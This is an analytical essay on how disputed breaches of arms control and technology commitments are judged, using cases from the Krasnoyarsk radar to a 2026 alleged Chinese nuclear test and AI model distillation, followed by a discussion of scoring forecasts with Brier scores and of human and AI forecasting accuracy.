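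The weakness of the American findings is that one party to the disputes writes them. The State Department needs the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, and it may put some findings in secret annexes. It also found the United States in compliance with all its own obligations. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, criticized an earlier edition for offering little evidence and for appearing while Washington was itself leaving arms control agreements. Other governments can reasonably treat a finding of "violation" as a sign of how sure American officials are, or wish to appear, and still ask to see the evidence.

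### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, to stop either side from building inland radars that could guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

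Both governments agreed on where the radar was but disputed its purpose, which a photograph of an unfinished building can't directly show. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. The Americans answered that it closely resembled a known Soviet early-warning radar, covered a gap in the Soviet warning network and pointed too low to be much good for watching satellites. In 1984 Reagan said the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in 1985 he called it a "violation" without the qualifier. Moscow countered that American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the treaty.

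In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress inspect the site. They reported that the radar was years from completion and did not yet break the treaty. The administration rejected that conclusion and refused to sign a new treaty on strategic weapons until Moscow dismantled the radar. In October 1989 Shevardnadze, still the Soviet foreign minister, told his parliament that the radar violated the treaty and that the leadership had taken four years to establish the truth.

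The Americans had inferred the radar's purpose correctly, and six years of Soviet denials turned out to have no value as evidence. But the charge was settled only because a new Soviet leadership had decided that the radar's diplomatic harm outweighed its value. Another Soviet government might have kept claiming indefinitely that the radar was for tracking satellites.

### Soviet nuclear tests and the seismic formula

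The "likely" violation in Reagan's 1984 report concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached stations abroad. They needed a formula to convert the magnitude of those waves into an explosive yield, *Y*, in kilotons, and the right formula depends on the rock. Two that seismologists have widely used are

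Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock beneath Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would produce a magnitude of about 6.08, which the Nevada formula would convert to about 465 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials knew they had to correct for the difference in rock, but experts disagreed about how much. An analyst who first subtracted 0.2 from the magnitude would still get about 260 kilotons, and could report apparent cheating by a state that was complying fully.

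Both sides agreed on the limit and could read a seismograph, but they had no agreed way to estimate a test's yield from the readings. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate during these years, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating".

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 reduced this uncertainty. American scientists lowered a cable into a hole near a Soviet nuclear device. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing indicated the yield. They could then compare that yield with the seismic magnitude. Soviet scientists made their own measurements in Nevada. The same year, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit, given measurement error.

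A protocol signed in 1990 gave each country the right to make such measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody can predict a yield exactly. Negotiators of a compute limit will face the same difficulty, so they would do well to agree on how to estimate the operations in a training run, and on a margin of error, before any run comes under suspicion.

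### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. It waited until 2017 to name the missile, the 9M729, and until November 2018 to explain how it thought Russia had cheated.

The treaty let a country test a sea-launched or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

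Russia said that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign military officers a launcher and a missile container near Moscow, but the Americans and most of their allies stayed away, saying that they could not judge a missile's range by looking at it parked. Russia also claimed that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The two countries discussed these charges in the treaty's Special Verification Commission, but neither could outvote the other there, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The NATO allies endorsed the American finding in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

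Outsiders could not check the American flight data, because the United States would not publish it for fear of revealing how it was collected. Better evidence came in October 2025, six years after the treaty ended, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. A Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, the missile's range is more than twice what Russia claimed. Russia could have modified the missile after 2019, but the simpler explanation is that the Americans were correct.

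### Commercial hacking after 2015

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks with the intent of giving its companies a commercial advantage. This did not cover ordinary spying. Chinese hackers who copied the plans of an American aircraft engine would break the promise if they did it for an aircraft manufacturer but not if they did it for the air force, even though both could use the same file.

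Nine months after the agreement, the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the promise, which nobody could enforce, may not have caused it. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, and it threatened sanctions in the weeks before the summit. The actual decline may also have been smaller than the reported one, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it noticed, and some analysts thought that more careful hackers in the civilian security ministry had taken over work from the army.

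By late 2018 American officials were openly saying that China had broken the agreement, and prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets from dozens of companies while working with that ministry. China denied it. The two governments had set up a ministerial dialogue to review complaints about hacking, but it met only a few times before lapsing, and no joint body ruled on whether China had broken the agreement. The fall in intrusions was probably real, but no one knows how much of it the promise caused, so the agreement is a poor precedent for both optimists and pessimists.

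### The nuclear test charge of February 2026

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the blast by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

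The wording had become much stronger in a short time. In its April 2025 edition, the State Department's unclassified findings included no new issues with nuclear testing and only a continuing "concern" about China, although the alleged test had taken place almost five years earlier. New analysis could explain the change, or officials may have declassified something they already knew. Beijing called the charge a fabricated pretext for resuming US nuclear tests. Trump had ordered the Pentagon in October 2025 to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

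The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 seismic event that a station in Kazakhstan recorded. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the American official Christopher Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Liang reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a wave pattern that can fit an explosion, but said earthquakes can produce a similar pattern when only one good station records them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in pictures of the site, though a well-hidden test might leave none.

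The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, made two statements that people have quoted selectively. Also on 6 February, it said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time (CTBTO, 2026). China's ambassador in Vienna said that this "fully demonstrates" that the charge was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). But the CTBTO had also said in that statement that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On 17 February it added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart and far below that level, and could not determine their cause with confidence.

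The ambassador therefore treated a failure to detect a test as proof of innocence. But a muffled, or "decoupled", explosion of a few hundred tonnes would look much smaller. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling in hard rock could make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller. The Semipalatinsk formula converts a magnitude of 2.75 to about 5 tonnes, so a decoupled explosion of roughly 100 to 200 tonnes could have produced that reading. The formula was meant for much larger yields and a different site from Lop Nur, so this suggests only that the alleged test was physically possible.

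The coordinates that the CTBTO published place the two events about 60 kilometres apart and both roughly 100 kilometres or more from the main testing area, which weakens the American account. But locations for such faint signals can be badly wrong. American intelligence has also raised a false alarm before, when it suspected in 1997 that an earthquake under the Kara Sea was a Russian nuclear test. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish institute, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. On the public evidence, analysts should treat a Chinese test as a serious possibility but not as an established breach.

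It is also somewhat unclear which promise a test would have broken. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it has not entered into force. Both also follow voluntary moratoria on testing. If China did set off a small nuclear explosion, it broke its moratorium and acted against a treaty it had signed, but American officials could not simply treat the explosion like a breach of a treaty in force.

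Nobody can settle the matter at present, because the treaty's on-site inspections and its procedure for clarifying suspicious events become available only when it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). In the meantime, other states respond largely according to their politics. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the non-aligned countries to refuse to criticise China on the basis of American claims, and suggest that the nuclear powers consult each other about activities at their old test sites. Detection may also improve. On 30 September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to get better at detecting small nuclear ones (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026).

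### The charge that Chinese companies distilled American models

A developer distils a strong model by sending it a very large number of questions, storing the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need to steal the strong model's weights, and it can gain some of that model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones.

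On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. The agencies also said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026).

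China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson defended distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms and said it was willing to discuss AI in the dialogue the two presidents had agreed to hold.

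Part of the dispute is about facts. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and its Claude models, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described a single campaign of 100,000 queries. American companies have the records, but they also compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders haven't seen most of the data. It is even harder to establish what Chinese officials knew, or how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. Just Security dates the suspicions to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. A long series of similar reports makes it more likely that some distillation took place, but is weak evidence about the government's role. The ministry's general defence of distillation isn't a clear denial that the named companies did it.

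No agreement between the two governments mentions distillation, so even if every factual claim is true, the Chinese companies didn't break a promise that Beijing made to Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic do restrict distillation in their terms of use, so a company that distilled their models to build a competitor may have broken a contract. Opening thousands of fake accounts might also break American law. According to CyberScoop, the US government alleges that the firms distilled models illegally.

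The closest thing to an agreed rule is the 2015 promise on commercial hacking. An American lawyer could argue that a model's abilities are a trade secret and that using fake accounts to copy them is theft. A Chinese lawyer could reply that a company that sells answers to anyone can't complain when a customer learns from them. Even if the copying is theft, the promise only forbids a government to "conduct or knowingly support" it. The American charge as published alleges only that Beijing was aware of what companies were doing, which is less than supporting them, so it doesn't accuse Beijing of breaking its promise.

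The two governments also have no agreed judge. An American court could rule on the contracts, but Beijing would not accept its ruling as a finding about China. The governments could discuss distillation in the AI dialogue, but nothing published gives the dialogue power to decide the matter. A negotiator should therefore leave this episode out of any count of broken promises. It is better evidence about whether Beijing would restrain companies that profit from copying American technology. It also gives some reason to want explicit rules about what companies may do under any future training limit.

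### Who can settle a charge

The bodies that handle such disputes differ in whether they can investigate, and in whether the accused can block a decision.

| Body | Who decides | Can it investigate? | Strongest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission, for the 1972 missile treaties | US and Soviet delegates, by agreement | No | A private understanding |
| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 35 governments, by vote | Yes, through the agency's inspectors | Reporting a state to the UN Security Council |
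| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Its member governments, by vote if necessary | Yes | Suspending a member's rights and referring the case to the UN |

The Standing Consultative Commission worked best on small problems. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States eventually changed its practice. Neither side had to admit anything in public. But when the commission discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar, the delegates could only repeat their governments' positions.

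At the IAEA, inspectors report their technical findings, and the board makes the political decision about whether a country has broken its obligations. No single country can veto that decision, but governments still vote with their interests in mind. In June 2025, board members who had read the same inspectors' reports split, with 19 voting to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, 3 voting against, and 11 abstaining.

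The OPCW can go further in naming the guilty party. In 2018 its members voted, over Russian objections, to let it identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017, and the following year members suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, but the findings gave other governments better evidence than an American or Russian assertion. The chemical weapons treaty also allows short-notice inspections, which only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop, though no government seems to have risked asking for one.

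Nothing comparable exists for promises between states about AI. The US–China dialogue and the planned incident channel have no published procedure for complaints. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to assess the technology, not to judge governments. The authorities that enforce the Californian and EU laws on AI can act against companies but have no jurisdiction over promises between Beijing and Washington.

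A full AI inspectorate may be years away. As a first step, the two governments could appoint a small joint group of engineers to establish technical facts, such as how many operations a training run used, and leave diplomats to decide whether a commitment was broken. Such a group would have helped in the dispute over Soviet test yields, where the main difficulty was establishing the facts. It would have done little about Krasnoyarsk, where the building was already visible to everyone. It could not help with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI until the governments agreed on what its words require.

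### Whether to name a breach in public

In his 1961 article *After Detection – What?*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it expects to suffer for the violation. If a government hides a rival's breach to protect an agreement, the rival learns that breaches are safe. Hiding the breach also prevents other members from responding and voters from demanding a response. DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that arms control also needs the political will to address non-compliance.

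This view has some historical support. Chinese intrusions began to fall around the time of the American indictments of May 2014, though Xi's reforms make it hard to say how much the indictments contributed. After years of public pressure, the Soviet Union admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty, and the treaty survived for another 13 years. Private pressure on Gorbachev over the secret Soviet biological weapons programme failed badly.

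Critics answer that a public charge makes it harder for the accused to back down. A government that might have quietly closed a laboratory now has to defend its honour, and it will look for a counter-charge, as Moscow did with the radar in Greenland. When the IAEA board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran said it would start up several thousand advanced centrifuges. The board made a stronger finding in June 2025. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, in an attack it had planned for months, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, after which the world knew less about Iran's uranium than before.

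A false charge can destroy a working agreement. If the United States had abandoned the Threshold Test Ban in 1984 over the "likely" violations, an error in a formula might have led it to give up a limit that Moscow was observing. Repeated charges without published evidence also make the next one easier to dismiss. Such charges are hard to avoid. In the 9M729 case, the details that would have persuaded outsiders were the ones Washington most wanted to protect.

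The two arguments are partly about timing. A government can ask its question in private, where a mistake does little harm, and go public if it gets no credible answer. The private stage needs a deadline, because a violator gains from delay and a hidden training run could finish in days. An AI agreement could give the accused state ten days to explain an anomaly and let the joint engineers in. If it refused, the other side could publish the refusal. That would be easier to prove than the breach, and the other side would not have to reveal how it had spotted the anomaly.

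## Scoring the judgements themselves

Once a referee has ruled on whether State B kept its promise, we can also check the predictions analysts made about B. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track how often their forecasts come true, so they don't know how accurate their analysts are or which way they tend to err.

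A forecast without a number is hard to score. In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success, but in their report to President John F. Kennedy the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report meant that the odds were not very good, but Kennedy thought they were favourable. The landing failed, but if it had succeeded, the phrase would have looked just as accurate.

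### Brier scores, calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance that B will keep its promise scores

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if B keeps it

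(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if B breaks it

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many forecasts. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Exaggerating worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 90 per cent.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Suppose counterparts keep 60 out of 100 promises. An analyst who gives every promise a 60 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help a negotiator decide which promises to rely on. A second analyst gives half of the promises a 90 per cent chance, and counterparts keep 45 of those 50. She gives the other half a 30 per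 cent chance, and counterparts keep 15. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she discriminates better, so the negotiator can see which promises are safer to rely on.

average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the share of promises kept times the share broken, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same promises. Discrimination measures how far the results in each group of forecasts differ from the overall rate. It is 0 for the analyst who always says 60 per cent and 0.09 for the sharper analyst, so their scores are 0.24 − 0 = 0.24 and 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15.

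A low score can be misleading because uncertainty depends on the questions. If states stay in 99 treaties out of 100, anyone who always forecasts 99 per cent will score about 0.01 without knowing anything about the states involved. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each language model's score on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket with the score it would have got by forecasting the base rate.

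Disputed breaches cause a worse problem. Suppose a negotiator forecasts 70 per cent for each of ten promises. One referee rules that the counterpart kept eight. Another reads the vague wording more strictly and rules that it kept four. The negotiator's average score is 0.17 under the first referee's rulings, which is fairly good, and 0.33 under the second's, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by always forecasting 50 per cent.

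Even an undisputed score measures only how well a negotiator predicted conduct. If B means to cheat but can't get enough chips, a negotiator who trusted B will get a good score despite misjudging B's intentions.

### When experience improves judgement

Negotiators rarely score their judgements, so they mostly rely on experience. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

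Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because sick babies show reliable signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Kahneman's early work interviewing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army met neither condition. He felt sure he could tell how candidates would do, and he felt just as sure about the next one even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

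AI negotiations offer some valid cues about what a counterpart will do. States tend to keep promises that require little sacrifice, and a government that has hired inspectors is more likely to be able to carry out its commitments. But a counterpart that learns which cues the other side relies on can fake some of them. Facial expressions are of little use, since people in lie detection experiments did barely better than chance. AI also changes so fast that a cue that worked in 2024 may already be out of date.

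The condition of practice and feedback is much further from being met. Few negotiators have dealt with more than a handful of AI commitments, and it may take years to learn how each one turned out.

They do get quick feedback on other things, such as whether a counterpart will accept a clause or turn up to a meeting, and they may become very good at predicting those. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, where a professional has real skill at some tasks and little at others that look similar. An experienced diplomat could be right to trust her sense that Beijing will sign an agreement, but wrong to give the same weight to her sense that it will still comply in three years.

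### Four obstacles to learning

It is hard to tell skill from luck with only a few cases. Suppose counterparts keep 80 per cent of their promises. One judge always forecasts an 80 per cent chance that a promise will be kept, and another always forecasts 60 per cent. After five promises, the worse judge still has a 26 per cent chance of having the better score. After 50, the chance is about 3 per cent. No government has made 50 promises about AI to another, so even with perfect scorekeeping, it would take a long time to identify the good negotiators.

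People often leave their jobs before their mistakes come to light, so they miss the chance to learn from them. By the time defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, many of the officials who had judged whether Moscow would honour the Biological Weapons Convention had presumably retired.

Hidden breaches are worse than delays because they can make the wrong judge look more accurate. Suppose counterparts break four promises out of ten, but the other side discovers only one of the breaches. If a trusting judge gave every promise a 90 per cent chance of being kept and an accurate judge gave each one 60 per cent, the trusting judge will score better, because nine of the ten promises appear to have been kept.

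| Judge | Score on the official record | Score on what really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting (always 90%) | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Accurate (always 60%) | 0.18 | 0.24 |

A ministry that used the official record would promote the trusting judge. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments like this, where experience produces wrong intuitions.

Hogarth's main example was an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A negotiator who expects the other side to cheat, and cuts off its chip supply as a precaution, could likewise provoke the breach she predicted.

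Monitoring can also make a good forecast look bad. If an analyst warns that B will probably cheat, and her government sends inspectors who deter it, she will seem to have been wrong. She should have given two forecasts, perhaps a 40 per cent chance of compliance without inspectors and 80 per cent with them. But once inspectors are sent, nobody can score the 40 per cent forecast, even though it was the reason for sending them.

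### How well experts forecast politics

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and he compared the forecasts with what happened.

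The experts did better than undergraduates, but their long-term forecasts were no better than those of attentive newspaper readers, and simple statistical models beat even the best experts. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to learn their patterns.

Shorter forecasts are more promising. In 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a forecasting competition called ACE. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), teams tried to find the best ways to collect and combine probability judgements about world events. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, covers two years of the competition, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The people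 who did well tended to keep doing well, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. They tended to be intelligent, politically knowledgeable and open-minded. People also did better if they were trained in probability or worked in teams that discussed their reasons.

Those forecasters had many clear questions, most of which resolved within months. AI negotiators lack such questions. The competition therefore suggests that people can learn to forecast world events if they get good feedback, but it does not suggest that negotiators have learned to do so without it.

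The best evidence on working intelligence analysts comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). The study covers reports that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The internal versions gave probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts determined what had happened, which left 1,514 usable forecasts.

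The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the base rate. They were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their forecasts accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best of Tetlock's experts. They tended to be underconfident, especially on difficult or important questions, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are more careful because they must defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers.

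However, the analysts chose what to forecast, so some of the difference may come from easier questions. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested this on another 3,622 forecasts and found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the good results. Some similar evidence comes from the United States, where researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, scored ten published intelligence products and found them reasonably well calibrated.

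Mandel and Barnes don't say how many of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts concerned another government's intentions or whether it would keep an agreement. The description of the study's public data, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), lists each forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame but not its subject. The forecast about launching a war clearly concerned intentions. But a war is hard to hide, so that correct forecast is little evidence of how well the same analysts would predict a secret training run.

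### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have probably caught up with very good human forecasters recently. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites 2024 results from a set of questions called ForecastBench, on which the best language models had Brier scores of 0.122 to 0.136. The general public scored 0.121, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier competitions, scored 0.096. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled humans. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

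Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus show the same rapid improvement. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind on Metaculus's scale. By the summer of 2026 they were 0.26 points behind, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. But *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, for the first time.

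Tests on past events can overstate a model's ability, because it may have learned the outcome in training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't reliably solve this. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

The main benefit of AI forecasting for a negotiator may be the number of forecasts it can produce. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A foreign ministry could now have an AI system forecast hundreds of small commitments, then compare the system's record with its officials' on the same questions. The ministry should probably not use a company's own model to predict whether that company will keep its word.

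Alexander also points out that we don't yet know how much of this skill carries over to less conventional questions, including conditional ones. Whether B would comply without inspectors is one such question. AI can't solve the problem of hidden breaches either, because a model trained on the official record will learn to treat them as compliance, as the record does.

### Does a structured method help?

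Intelligence agencies often try to improve judgement by giving analysts a procedure. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed to stop analysts from noticing only the evidence that fits their favourite theory. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. She then adds up only the negative ratings and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

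This rule can give strange results. Suppose that four pieces of evidence strongly support the hypothesis that B will keep its training limit (rated 2 each) and one strongly contradicts it (−2). Against the hypothesis that B will cheat, the same five pieces are rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so it favours cheating, which scores −1, over keeping the limit, which scores −2.

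Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, were trained in ACH and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The correct answer, according to Bayes' theorem, was a tribe with a 46 per cent probability. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities the same analysts gave.

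| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes (the base rates) | 12% | 52% |
| Average total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

ACH didn't improve accuracy. The analysts who used it were better at recognising which facts were informative, but this didn't help them reach the right answer. The difference in average error was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that ACH does harm. Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the trial tested the method as analysts use it in practice.

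The task was tidier than any real negotiation, because the analysts had all the relevant facts and knew they were true. ACH could conceivably help more with messy evidence, but its supporters would have to show that. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that an ACH-style grid did not reduce confirmation bias, which it was designed to prevent, among 161 students and university staff. They also found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts didn't have that bias in the first place.

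Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' judgements much more. If someone gives four hypotheses 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, so Mandel and colleagues would subtract 5 from each to bring it to 100. This correction cut the average error by 35 per cent, and averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Averaging reduced the error in randomly generated answers by a similar amount, so some of this is less impressive than it sounds. But averaging the analysts' answers also helped put the four tribes in the right order, which it didn't do for random answers.

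A negotiating team could copy this in an afternoon. Each member would privately write down the chances that B will keep its limit, break it in secret or withdraw openly. Someone would then adjust each member's figures to add up to 100 per cent and average them across the team.

### Three questions to score

A good forecast question has a deadline, a source of evidence, a named referee and a rule for what happens if the evidence never appears. The three questions below concern live commitments. The referees are suggestions, and none has agreed to the job.

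| Question and deadline | Source | Referee | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 31 December 2026, Washington time, will OpenAI have publicly named an external auditor hired under the White House Accord? | OpenAI's website and White House statements | Three lawyers with no ties to the signatories | Whether the auditor is independent and can see unreleased models |
| By 30 June 2027, will both governments have confirmed that they exchanged a message, test or real, over the US–China incident channel? | Official American and Chinese websites | A retired diplomat from a third country whom both accept | Whether either would report an embarrassing incident |
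| Will Anthropic start pretraining the model it has delayed before 1 January 2027? | Anthropic's training records | METR's team inside the company, reporting by 31 March 2027 | How much Anthropic gave up by waiting |

Two referees could easily disagree on the auditor question. OpenAI already has agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. One referee might count them as external auditors, while another might insist on a new contract. A forecaster who said 70 per cent would score 0.09 or 0.49 depending on the ruling, so the question should count an organisation only if OpenAI itself describes it as its auditor under the Accord. Asking the same question about all six signatories would give six results instead of one, though they wouldn't be fully independent if the companies copy each other.

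The question about the incident channel would be scored "no" if the channel worked but Beijing chose not to mention it. That is a real possibility, because neither government has published much about the dialogue. A forecaster therefore has to predict both whether the officials will use the channel and whether they will say so.

METR might never report on the start date in the Anthropic question. If silence counted as compliance, a hidden breach would improve the scores of everyone who trusted Anthropic. Cancelling the question would be fairer, but forecasters who trusted Anthropic would still score better than they should if Anthropic were more likely to withhold its records after breaking the promise. Breaches would then be more common among cancelled questions than among scored ones.

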